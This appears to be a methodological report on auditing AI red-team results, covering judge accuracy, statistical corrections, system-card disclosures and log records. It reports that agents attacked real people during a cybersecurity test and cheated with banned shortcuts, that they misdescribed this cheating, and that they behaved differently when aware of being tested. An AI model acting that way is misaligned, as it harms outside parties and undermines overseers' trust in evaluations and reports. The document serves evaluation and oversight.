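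*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how automated judges perform when the attack or the target model changes. It used 100 requests from HarmBench to run five kinds of attack on four open models, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. It then tested four specialised safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45 percent of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to undisguised requests and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model, so no single correction for its errors would fit both models.

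Judge errors inflate the measured success rates of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. If a judge has an FPR of 1 percent and its errors are independent, 50 attempts against a system that never complies will produce at least one apparent success 39 percent of the time. In one of the comparisons by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate and the lowest after correction for false positives. Measuring a success rate within k attempts therefore requires a much more accurate judge than measuring a one-shot rate does, or a person who checks the flagged responses.

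Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Other studies report far better judges. The judge in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) matched the majority verdict of three experts on 98 of 100 conversations. In *SynChain* (2026), a judge that read the logs of computer-using agents agreed with people on 96 of 100 runs. A log shows whether an agent carried out a forbidden action, which is easier to judge than whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous.

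Much of the difference comes from which responses people labelled. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and by their counts only 22 percent were. This left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so their figures understate how accurate judges would be on a complete test. A random sample full of plain refusals can make a judge look too reliable, because the judge can score well on it and still misclassify the difficult cases that determine the success rate.

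Small validation samples can also hide a one-sided error. All four mistakes in *SynChain* were false positives. The paper reports a p-value of 0.125 and finds no evidence of systematic disagreement, but the significance test could not have produced a lower p-value with only four disagreements.

### A validation on current models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues describe one of the more careful validations in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Their organisation, FAR.AI, tests how well leading models resist requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. A response counts as a successful attack only if three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and harmful content, all reach fixed thresholds. Five members of the red team labelled 600 responses under written instructions, which include rules for ambiguous cases. For example, if the attacker asks for a program to overload a website and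 gets a working page for stealing passwords, the attack counts as a failure because the answer does not serve the attacker's goal.

The judge wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6 percent of successful ones. It missed 11 percent of successful attacks in cybersecurity and 33 percent in biology. It wrongly flagged failed attacks most often in chemical weapons, at 7.6 percent. The measured success rates are probably lower than the true rates, by amounts that differ between fields.

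The design may make the judge look better than it is. The team relabelled only the 84 responses on which the person and the judge had disagreed, without showing the reviewers either verdict, and changed 18 labels. This recheck could increase the labels' agreement with the judge but not reduce it.

The other feature is that the team chose 400 of the 600 responses partly by the judge's verdict, aiming for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged ones. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 responses, 90 of them correctly, and misses 99 successes among the other 9,900. Its TPR is 90/189, or 48 percent. In a sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses, people would find about 90 successes among the flagged responses and one among the unflagged, so the TPR would appear to be 99 percent. Analysts can correct for this by weighting each labelled response by the number of responses it represents.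 Timm and colleagues do not describe doing so, and if their judge flagged fewer than half of the responses in the full test, it missed more than 23.6 percent of successes.

The remaining 200 responses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the review none of them counted as a successful attack. The judge's TPR on those two models is unknown, because a TPR can only be measured on real successes. This will be common with well-defended systems. As a positive control, an auditor could mix known harmful responses, written in the target's style, into the judge's queue and count how many it flags.

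### Scoring the same response twice

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared 6,474 pairs of verdicts that the same judge gave on identical text at temperature zero. The numerical score differed in 17.6 percent of pairs, and the verdict on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7 percent. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that when safety judges chose the better of two responses at temperature zero, the least consistent judge changed up to 5.7 percent of its choices.

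When a judge scores the same outputs repeatedly, its average scores vary less than its single verdicts. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images, scored the same outputs three times, and the average scores barely changed for most models. This randomness therefore matters to an auditor mainly when a decision depends on a few responses, as it does when one successful attack separates a pass from a fail.

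Taking the majority of several verdicts makes the result more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the judge score every response five times. One of the researchers then labelled the 341 responses on which the five verdicts were split, and agreed with the majority on 56 percent, no better than chance.

Their judge also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second model judged that the attack had succeeded in 167 of them. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences tested. The auditors' rule for missing paperwork would count all 240 as successes until someone checks them, which is safer because any error would overstate the success rate.

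### When people disagree

All these error rates are measured against human labels, but people disagree too. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), three evaluators gave the same label to 726 of 1,000 items. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 82 percent of safety labels, while the model judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 90 percent. A majority verdict is steadier than one person's and therefore easier to match, so the higher figure does not show that the judge is more reliable than an expert.

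Raw agreement can also look high because nearly every response gets the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The FAR.AI labellers had a kappa of 0.80. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people labelled prompts that an existing safety filter had misclassified, and their kappa was only 0.55.

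Some disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Schwinn's labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. FAR.AI's labellers required specific, usable guidance. A vague and mistaken recipe could therefore count as a success for Schwinn's labellers but not for FAR.AI's, without either making an error.

Model judges disagree for the same reason. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six judges on the same responses in six languages. The judges were more consistent about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right.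 There may be no right answer without a written rule on financial advice.

### Correcting the rate

The simplest correction is to ignore the judge, have people label a random sample of the responses, and calculate an ordinary confidence interval from their labels. This avoids the judge's errors, but labelling is expensive and a small sample gives a wide interval.

Both Gao and Schwinn's team multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false positives but not for missed successes, and precision changes with the true rate. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5 percent on a dataset where 45 percent of attacks had succeeded. If only 1 percent of attacks succeed and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it will label 16.8 percent as successful. Multiplying by 0.835 gives 14 percent, which is fourteen times the true rate.

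A better method solves the formula for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the opening example, (2.88 − 2) / (90 − 2) recovers the true rate of 1 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The method needs a judge that can tell success from failure, because if the TPR is only slightly higher than the FPR, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the other figures cause very large errors in the estimate.

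The TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the interval. With n scored responses, and human labels for m₁ successful and m₀ failed attacks, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

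where p is the measured rate. Suppose a judge flags 400 of 2,000 responses, and labels for 100 successes and 100 failures put its TPR at 90 percent and its FPR at 5 percent. The corrected rate is 17.6 percent. The interval depends heavily on what the tester assumes about the judge:

| Assumption about the judge | Estimated rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no errors | 20.0% | ±1.8 points |
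| Its error rates are known exactly | 17.6% | ±2.1 points |
| Its error rates come from 200 labels | 17.6% | ±4.8 points |

Scoring more responses would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's false positive rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few failed and a few successful attacks first, then adding more labels of whichever kind contributes most to the interval's width. Here, labelling 150 failed attacks and 50 successful ones would reduce the margin to about 4.3 points at the same cost.

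The formula is often unreliable for rare failures. If people find 4 false positives among 200 failed attacks, the estimated FPR is 2 percent, but its exact confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 5.0 percent. A measured rate of 2.9 percent is then compatible with any true rate from zero to about 2.6 percent, however many attacks the tester runs. The corrected rate can also be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product and film recommendations, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the FPR was estimated from only three labels.

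In such cases, it is better to have people check every flagged response and a random sample of the others. If 288 of 10,000 responses are flagged, people might confirm 90 as successes. If they then find no successes among 500 of the 9,712 unflagged responses, that group probably contains at most 58, at 95 percent confidence. This requires 788 human labels and puts the success rate in the test between 0.9 and about 1.5 percent.

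### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small set of human labels with the judge's verdicts on everything else. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a refined version, which estimates the success rate as

h + λ(J − j)

Here h is the success rate people found in the labelled sample, j is the judge's rate on the same sample, and J is the judge's rate on the remaining responses. The weight λ depends on how useful the judge is. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it applies the judge's full adjustment.

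Suppose people label 300 randomly chosen responses out of about 5,000 and find 54 successes, or 18 percent. The judge flags 63 of the 300, or 21 percent, but only 20 percent of the rest. The labelled sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of successes than the rest, so with λ at 1 the estimate is 18 + (20 − 21), or 17 percent. If the human labels and the judge disagree on 21 of the 300, the margin of error is about 3 points, compared with more than 4 from the human labels alone.

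The two methods differ in whether labels can be reused. Solving the formula lets a tester apply one set of judge error rates to many systems, provided the judge errs equally often on all of them. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each system. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it stays valid when successes are more common in the labelled data than in the test, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. An auditor can avoid that bias by drawing the labelled sample at random from the test itself. Because judges' errors vary so much between targets and attacks, new labels for each system are usually safer.

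### What an auditor can ask for

An auditor should ask for the written success criterion before looking at any rate. The criterion should specify whether partial or mistaken help counts as success, and how to handle cases where the judge refuses to answer. The auditor can then ask people who have not seen the judge's verdicts to apply the criterion to a few dozen borderline responses. If they cannot agree, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone estimates the judge's errors.

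The developer should also provide the human-labelled subsample itself, with each person's label, the judge's verdict and how the responses were chosen. The auditor can then recalculate the error rates, correct for uneven selection and see whether the labellers knew the judge's verdict. Keeping the judge's version, instructions and settings makes it possible to rerun the scoring.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each target system and attack method. With four systems and five attack types, 100 labels for each combination would mean paying for 2,000 labels. Even if the judge produces no false positives on 100 failed attacks, its FPR could still be as high as 3 percent. An auditor with a limited budget should concentrate the labels on combinations where the measured rate is close to the tolerable rate, since judge errors are most likely to change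 the decision there.

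## What published reports, joint tests and replays show

An auditor outside the developer usually starts with the system card, the document in which a developer summarises a new model's safety tests. Kaur reviewed nine such public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in all nine gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate. None described the dependence between trials, so a reader could not adjust an interval for clustering.

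Kaur calls the review preliminary and does not identify the one complete result. The Claude 2 card, one of the nine reviewed, reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, which would qualify.

Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and category of harm. The fields include the trial unit, the exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between those responses, the detection rate on a positive control and the strongest claim that the design supports. Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the necessary data. They do have the counts, but few will know how often their procedure flags a sound model, and measuring that takes new runs. The template also has no field for the judge's error rates, the temperature or the safeguards in force, and an auditor should ask for all three.

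### System cards published in 2026

Some developers now publish more detail, at least on prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. VentureBeat compared the disclosures of four companies, using Anthropic's card of May 2026 and OpenAI's of April:

| Company and model | Published injection tests | Results for repeated attempts |
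|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | At 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services | None (a single score) |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None | None |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks | None |

Only Anthropic's card shows how the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI's score measures how well the model resists known attacks. Both companies have since released newer models, and their reporting may have changed.

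VentureBeat reports attack success rates from Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by type of use, number of attempts and whether safeguards were in place. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

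If 17.8 percent of attempts had succeeded in every scenario, practically all scenarios would have had at least one success within 200 attempts. About a fifth had none, so the weakness was concentrated in certain scenarios.

Calculating confidence intervals for these rates requires the number of scenarios. The rates match 11/14 (78.6 percent) and 8/14 (57.1 percent), so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. In that case, the exact 95 percent confidence intervals would be 49 to 95 percent and 29 to 82 percent, and the safeguards would have made a net difference in three scenarios. Even if only three scenarios changed, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time. With 28 scenarios and six changes, all in the same direction, that probability would fall to 3 percent.

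For the newer Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder. If the scenarios are independent, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3 percent. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5, 2.6 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. A test with 80 percent power needs about 460 independent trials per model to distinguish Opus 4.8 from Opus 5 at these rates. Ranking the three models with the lowest rates requires a much larger test, because distinguishing 2.6 from 2.0 percent alone takes about 9,800 trials per model.

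Gray Swan also runs a benchmark called ART with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. According to *Gray Swan*, a page on the company's role in testing Claude Mythos Preview, the benchmark had 19 scenarios for hidden instructions. Even if a model resisted every attack in all 19, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios with a weakness would be 15 percent. Gray Swan and Anthropic found errors in the benchmark's grading and corrected them before publishing the results. An auditor comparing scores from different dates has to check that both used the corrected grading.

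### Which configuration the developer tested

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A success rate measured on one configuration may be wrong for the other.

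Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes running the company's standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1 and states that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. To weigh that statement, an auditor would need figures for the number of campaigns and the detection rate on a positive control.

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions used on the company's website, claude.ai, than through direct access with no standing instructions. A company that builds its own product on the model cannot assume that it will get the website's results.

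For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also measured how often the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Each trial was one transcript from an automated audit. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

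*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is serious for anyone using the audit's failure rates. If the model misbehaved only when it did not suspect a test, a measured rate of 1 percent across all transcripts would mean a rate of about 1.8 percent in the 57 percent where it had no such suspicion. The understatement could be larger if the model recognises the most dangerous scenarios as tests most easily.

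### Which gaps between models survive clustering

Outside organisations also publish comparisons. In September 2026, Scale AI, which tests models for developers and public bodies, sent six models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. People wrote these single-message prompts to cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on.

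*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a violation rate of 44 percent for the worst model, an open-weight model that anyone can download. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16 percent, and the best two stayed below 1 percent.

With one response per prompt and independent prompts, the margin of error on the 44 percent is 2.3 points. But each tactic has about 92 prompts on average, so a correlation of 0.1 between results within a tactic would give a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample size of about 182. The margin would rise to 7.2 points, still far smaller than the gap of at least 28 points to the closed models. If every prompt with the same tactic gave the same result, there would be only 20 independent trials per model, and the gap would be only just statistically significant.

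The order of the best two models is much less certain. Suppose one had 18 violations (1.0 percent) and the other had 9 (0.5 percent). Even if the prompts were independent, two equally safe models would have a 12 percent chance of producing a split at least that uneven.

The low rates also show that the judge wrongly flagged no more than about 1 percent of the harmless answers from the best two models, because otherwise their measured rates would have exceeded 1 percent. The rates don't show how many violations the judge missed. Scale's written method has human graders score how harmful the request is before they read the response, because seeing a harmless answer first makes the request look innocent. Oathout and colleagues also advise testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, so rates from single messages cover only part of the threat they describe.

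AISI published results on cheating in cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or banned action as a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

If all runs were independent, the 5-point gap between the first and last of these would have a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 9.1 points. A design effect of 1.55 would widen the interval enough to reach zero. With five runs per task, a correlation of 0.14 between runs of the same task would be enough to do this. A reader who singles out this gap because it is the largest of the six pairwise gaps should also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes it non-significant even if the runs are independent.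 The other five gaps are within sampling error without either adjustment. Comparing the models task by task might reveal clearer differences, but would require the individual results.

An auditor also cannot rely on the models' own accounts of whether they cheated. AISI found that the models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a banned action as allowed.

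### Counting an incident in runs and actions

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cybersecurity test. Some of the AI agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI (2026) writes that no real-world harm resulted.

Three publications count the same event in different ways. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 runs with attempted attacks among 122 runs of one challenge, spread over several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the number of separate attempts, 19, including 17 by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs with attempts for Mythos 5 alone, 9 of 43.

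The overall rate of 8 percent averages models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 21 percent of its 43 runs (Wilson interval 11 to 35 percent), while the other models did so in 1 of their 79 runs combined. Dividing the 17 actions by Mythos 5's 43 runs would give 40 percent, which overstates the chance that a run contains such an action, because some runs contained several.

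All 43 runs were attempts at the same challenge, so the interval does not apply to other challenges. AISI had also deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The rate therefore does not apply to the safeguarded model that the public uses.

### Restarting the agent from the same point

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 repeatedly acted against a real software project and its maintainer, while describing the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. Nobody could tell from the transcript alone whether this was a rare accident or what the model would usually do in that position. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the task many times (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

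Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The AISI researchers took a summary from just before a key step against the project and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They prepared 16 further edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the model was on the real internet. Another model, Claude Opus 5, made up realistic responses to the agent's commands, and nothing reached the internet.

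For each of ten models, the researchers ran 25 restarts at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 edits in steps of two. That made 225 runs per model, each limited to 50 turns. A run counted as a continued attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. Across all ten models, 42 percent of runs met that criterion.

Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with the full set of 16 edits, which gives a one-sided 95 percent lower bound of 89 percent on its rate of continuing in that position. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, or 12 percent, with an exact confidence interval from 3 to 31 percent. The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, while the evidence about the maintainer had no detectable effect in this test.

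The researchers also stopped the task at the same point and asked the models direct questions. With about four edits in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task it attacked as often as before. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they had called the attack harmful when asked. The result depended on the wording of the question, and only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when asked whether the maintainer was real. A model's correct answers about a rule are therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule during a long task.

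Repeated restarts add a rate to what a transcript shows, and they allow a controlled comparison in which only chosen sentences differ. Every restart began with a summary in which the model had already taken steps against the project, whereas the original runs began with an empty history and led to unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 cases. The 25 out of 25 result is therefore the rate at which the model continued after taking such steps, and should not be used as the chance that it starts. More restarts would make the estimate more precise for this incident but would not show how the model behaves in others.

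### A hundred related scenarios

To test other situations, Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated process to write 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at the task and gave the model a chance to attack an outside party. The researchers ran each of eight models on every challenge two to five times. The table shows how often the models reached the last stage, an attempt to deliver harmful code to someone outside the test.

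| Model | Runs | Reached the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Because the number of scenarios and repeats is known, a reader can work out how much clustering could matter. In the worst case, all repeats of a scenario give the same result and each model has only 100 independent trials. These are approximate 95 percent margins for four of the gaps:

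| Comparison | Gap | Margin with independent runs | Margin in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 28 points | ±6.8 | ±13.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8 | 24 points | ±6.5 | ±10.6 |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 7 points | ±3.9 | ±5.7 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 point | ±4.4 | ±7.3 |

The first three gaps are still distinguishable from chance, though the third only narrowly. The last gap was not distinguishable from chance to begin with. For the two models with no attacks, the worst-case upper bound is 3.0 percent, however many times the researchers repeated each scenario. These margins assume that the 100 scenarios are unrelated. One process wrote them all, so some may be close variants of others, in which case the true margins would be wider.

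Confidence intervals don't account for problems with several of the rates. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs before reaching the turn limit, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never attacked, and an auditor who saw only their zero rates would treat them as equivalent, but their reasons differed. The main reason in GPT-5.5's written reasoning was practical obstacles, and the researchers warn that it could act differently where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5's main reason was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

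The comparison is also complicated by whether the models recognized the simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate may not hold on a real network. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends. The later Anthropic models, which attacked far less, suspected such a test much more often. The drop from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 is much too large to be chance, but the researchers cannot say with confidence whether the newer model is better behaved or better at noticing tests.

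The judge's verdicts also need checking against human labels, because the judge, Opus 5, both simulated the environment and was one of the eight models tested.

### Two organisations with the same transcripts

AISI and Anthropic worked on the incident together. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Each organisation published its own analysis in October 2026. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a third review.

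Sharing the transcripts lets the three organisations challenge each other's readings of what the model did, but it adds no trials because they are all examining the same runs. The new evidence on rates comes from the restarts and the 100 scenarios, and another laboratory would have to run its own trials to test those figures independently.

Anthropic also examined separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos 5's reasoning was similarly biased towards treating real targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged one of these incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A red-team judge that reads a model's explanations could be misled in the same way. An auditor can test for this by having the judge score some runs again using only the commands and their results.

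## Records that let another party check a result

An auditor who was absent from a test needs enough records to recompute the success rate from the individual trials and to rerun the attack. METR can review the July 2026 incident because AISI kept the full transcripts, but readers of a system card usually get only a percentage.

### What a tester should keep

In July 2026 a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union issued guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Red-team testing is outside its scope, but an auditor of a red-team test needs the same records:

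- the model's full inputs and outputs, and its interactions with its environment, such as the commands an agent ran and what they returned
- the judge's logs, if an AI model scored the responses
- the model version and the provider that served it
- the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact version of the test software
- all settings, including the temperature, prompt templates and scoring rules
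- a label on each run that gives its purpose, such as debugging, development or final test

The guidance also asks evaluators to note whether safeguards were on, and to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why.

A red team has to record some material that an ordinary benchmark lacks. If another AI model wrote the attacks, the record should include that model's version, instructions and outputs. If a person wrote them, it should include every message, even the failed attempts, and the time spent, because the whole campaign counts as one trial. For an agent, the tester also needs to keep a copy of the starting environment, because the same prompt may have a different effect once the files or customer records have changed.

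### What researchers found in real logs

A list of scores may not show the reason for a result. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) gives an example from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Scores were unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed that this was because the agent had declined to take key steps or stopped halfway in several runs. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed some of these cases, because models refuse in varied language. An AI scanner with four defined categories of refusal did much better. It matched a researcher's labels on 99 percent of 400 transcripts, although only one person had assigned them.

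In a red-team test, an attack can fail because the agent refused to attempt it or because it tried and lacked the skill. Only a refusal is evidence that safety training worked, and an auditor needs the transcript to tell which happened.

The environment's output can matter as much as the model's. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the model a clue that it was in a test. Researchers noticed this only later, and they could not have found it in a log that left out the error messages.

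In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models on the airline tasks from τ-bench and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. Without these 25 tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance that all five runs of a task succeed) rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

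Part of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers looked for faults mainly in tasks that almost every agent had failed. Going by the two averages, pass^5 on the excluded tasks was only about 1.6 percent. The researchers checked each task by hand, so the exclusions may well be right. But a developer could similarly lower an attack success rate by looking for faults only in the attacks that worked. An auditor should ask for the rate with and without the excluded items, and for the evidence for excluding each one.

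In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. The same logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weakness not visible in their similar pass^5 scores. Because the grading itself can be wrong, Kirgis and colleagues want every log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

### The fields of an Inspect log

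Inspect is AISI's open-source software for running AI tests, and it writes a log file for every task. A *sample* is one test item, such as an attack prompt, and an *epoch* is one repetition of it. An attack sent 50 times therefore appears as 50 entries with the same sample id and different epoch numbers. These are the main parts of the file, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*:

| Part of the log | Main contents | Use to an auditor |
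|---|---|---|
| status | Started, success, cancelled or error | Shows whether the run finished ("success" does not mean a successful attack) |
| eval | Task version, sample ids, model, generation settings, number of epochs, software packages | Setting up the same test |
| eval.revision | Code commit, and a "dirty" flag for uncommitted changes | Finding the exact test code |
| plan | The steps the software ran, with their parameters | Repeating the procedure |
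| samples | Id, epoch, input, messages, events, output, scores, errors and retries | Recomputing the rate and checking each verdict |
| results | Total and completed samples, summary scores | Comparing the reported rate with the recomputed one |
| stats | Start and end times, tokens used | Comparing the log with the provider's bills |
| log_updates | Later edits to tags and metadata, with author and reason | Seeing who changed what |

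An auditor can recompute an attack success rate from the id, epoch and scores fields of each sample entry. The auditor groups the entries by id, counts the epochs with a successful attack and divides by the number of epochs. The same fields also give the success rate within k attempts and the correlation between responses to one prompt. The auditor then has to account for any entry without a usable score, which the error, limit and invalidation fields can help explain. Comparing the number of entries with the planned total shows whether any are missing.

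Rerunning an attack requires more than its saved settings. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a command that exports a run's settings to a file, which Inspect can use to start a new run. This restores the configuration but not the model, which the provider may have changed. If the log's "dirty" flag is on, the code had uncommitted changes, so the recorded commit does not fully identify what ran. By default, Inspect saves raw requests and responses only for errors and the first few calls to each model, so a red team should turn on full logging before it starts.

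People can also change a log after the test. UK AISI's *inspect log* documents a command that excludes chosen samples from the metrics and rewrites the file in place. If a test had 7 successes in 50 samples and the tester excluded four of the successes, the reported rate would fall from 14 percent to 6.5 percent (3 in 46). The file would still contain the old scores, the name of the person who made the change and their stated reason, so an auditor could reverse it. But Inspect's programming tools also let a user load a log, alter its contents directly and save it again, so the edit history does not protect against fraud.

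### Kaur's reporting template

A regulator with hundreds of results to review will start from summaries. Kaur's 22-field template is a good basis for one. Its entries differ in how an auditor can check them:

| Entries in the template | Where an auditor can check them |
|---|---|
| Trial unit, number of trials, number of failures, responses per prompt | The log, by counting |
| Correlation, effective sample size, exact upper bound, bound adjusted for clustering | The log, by recalculating |
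| Harm category and threat model, smallest effect the test should detect, power, evidence threshold | A plan written before the test |
| How often the procedure finds harm in faulty and in acceptable models, and the likelihood ratio | Logs of separate runs on reference models |
| Distance from deployed use, consistency across rewordings, success of unfamiliar kinds of attack | Further tests |
| Strongest claim the design supports, and whether the harm may be too rare to test | The other entries |

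The entry for the strongest claim limits what a developer can write in a press release. Suppose 520 attacks all fail. If the regulator is worried about a harm rate of 1 percent, the developer may claim a tenfold reduction in the odds of elevated risk. At 0.01 percent, it may claim only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 174. For a harm too rare to test, Kaur wants the developer to state that a clean result cannot certify the category and to name the other evidence it relies on.

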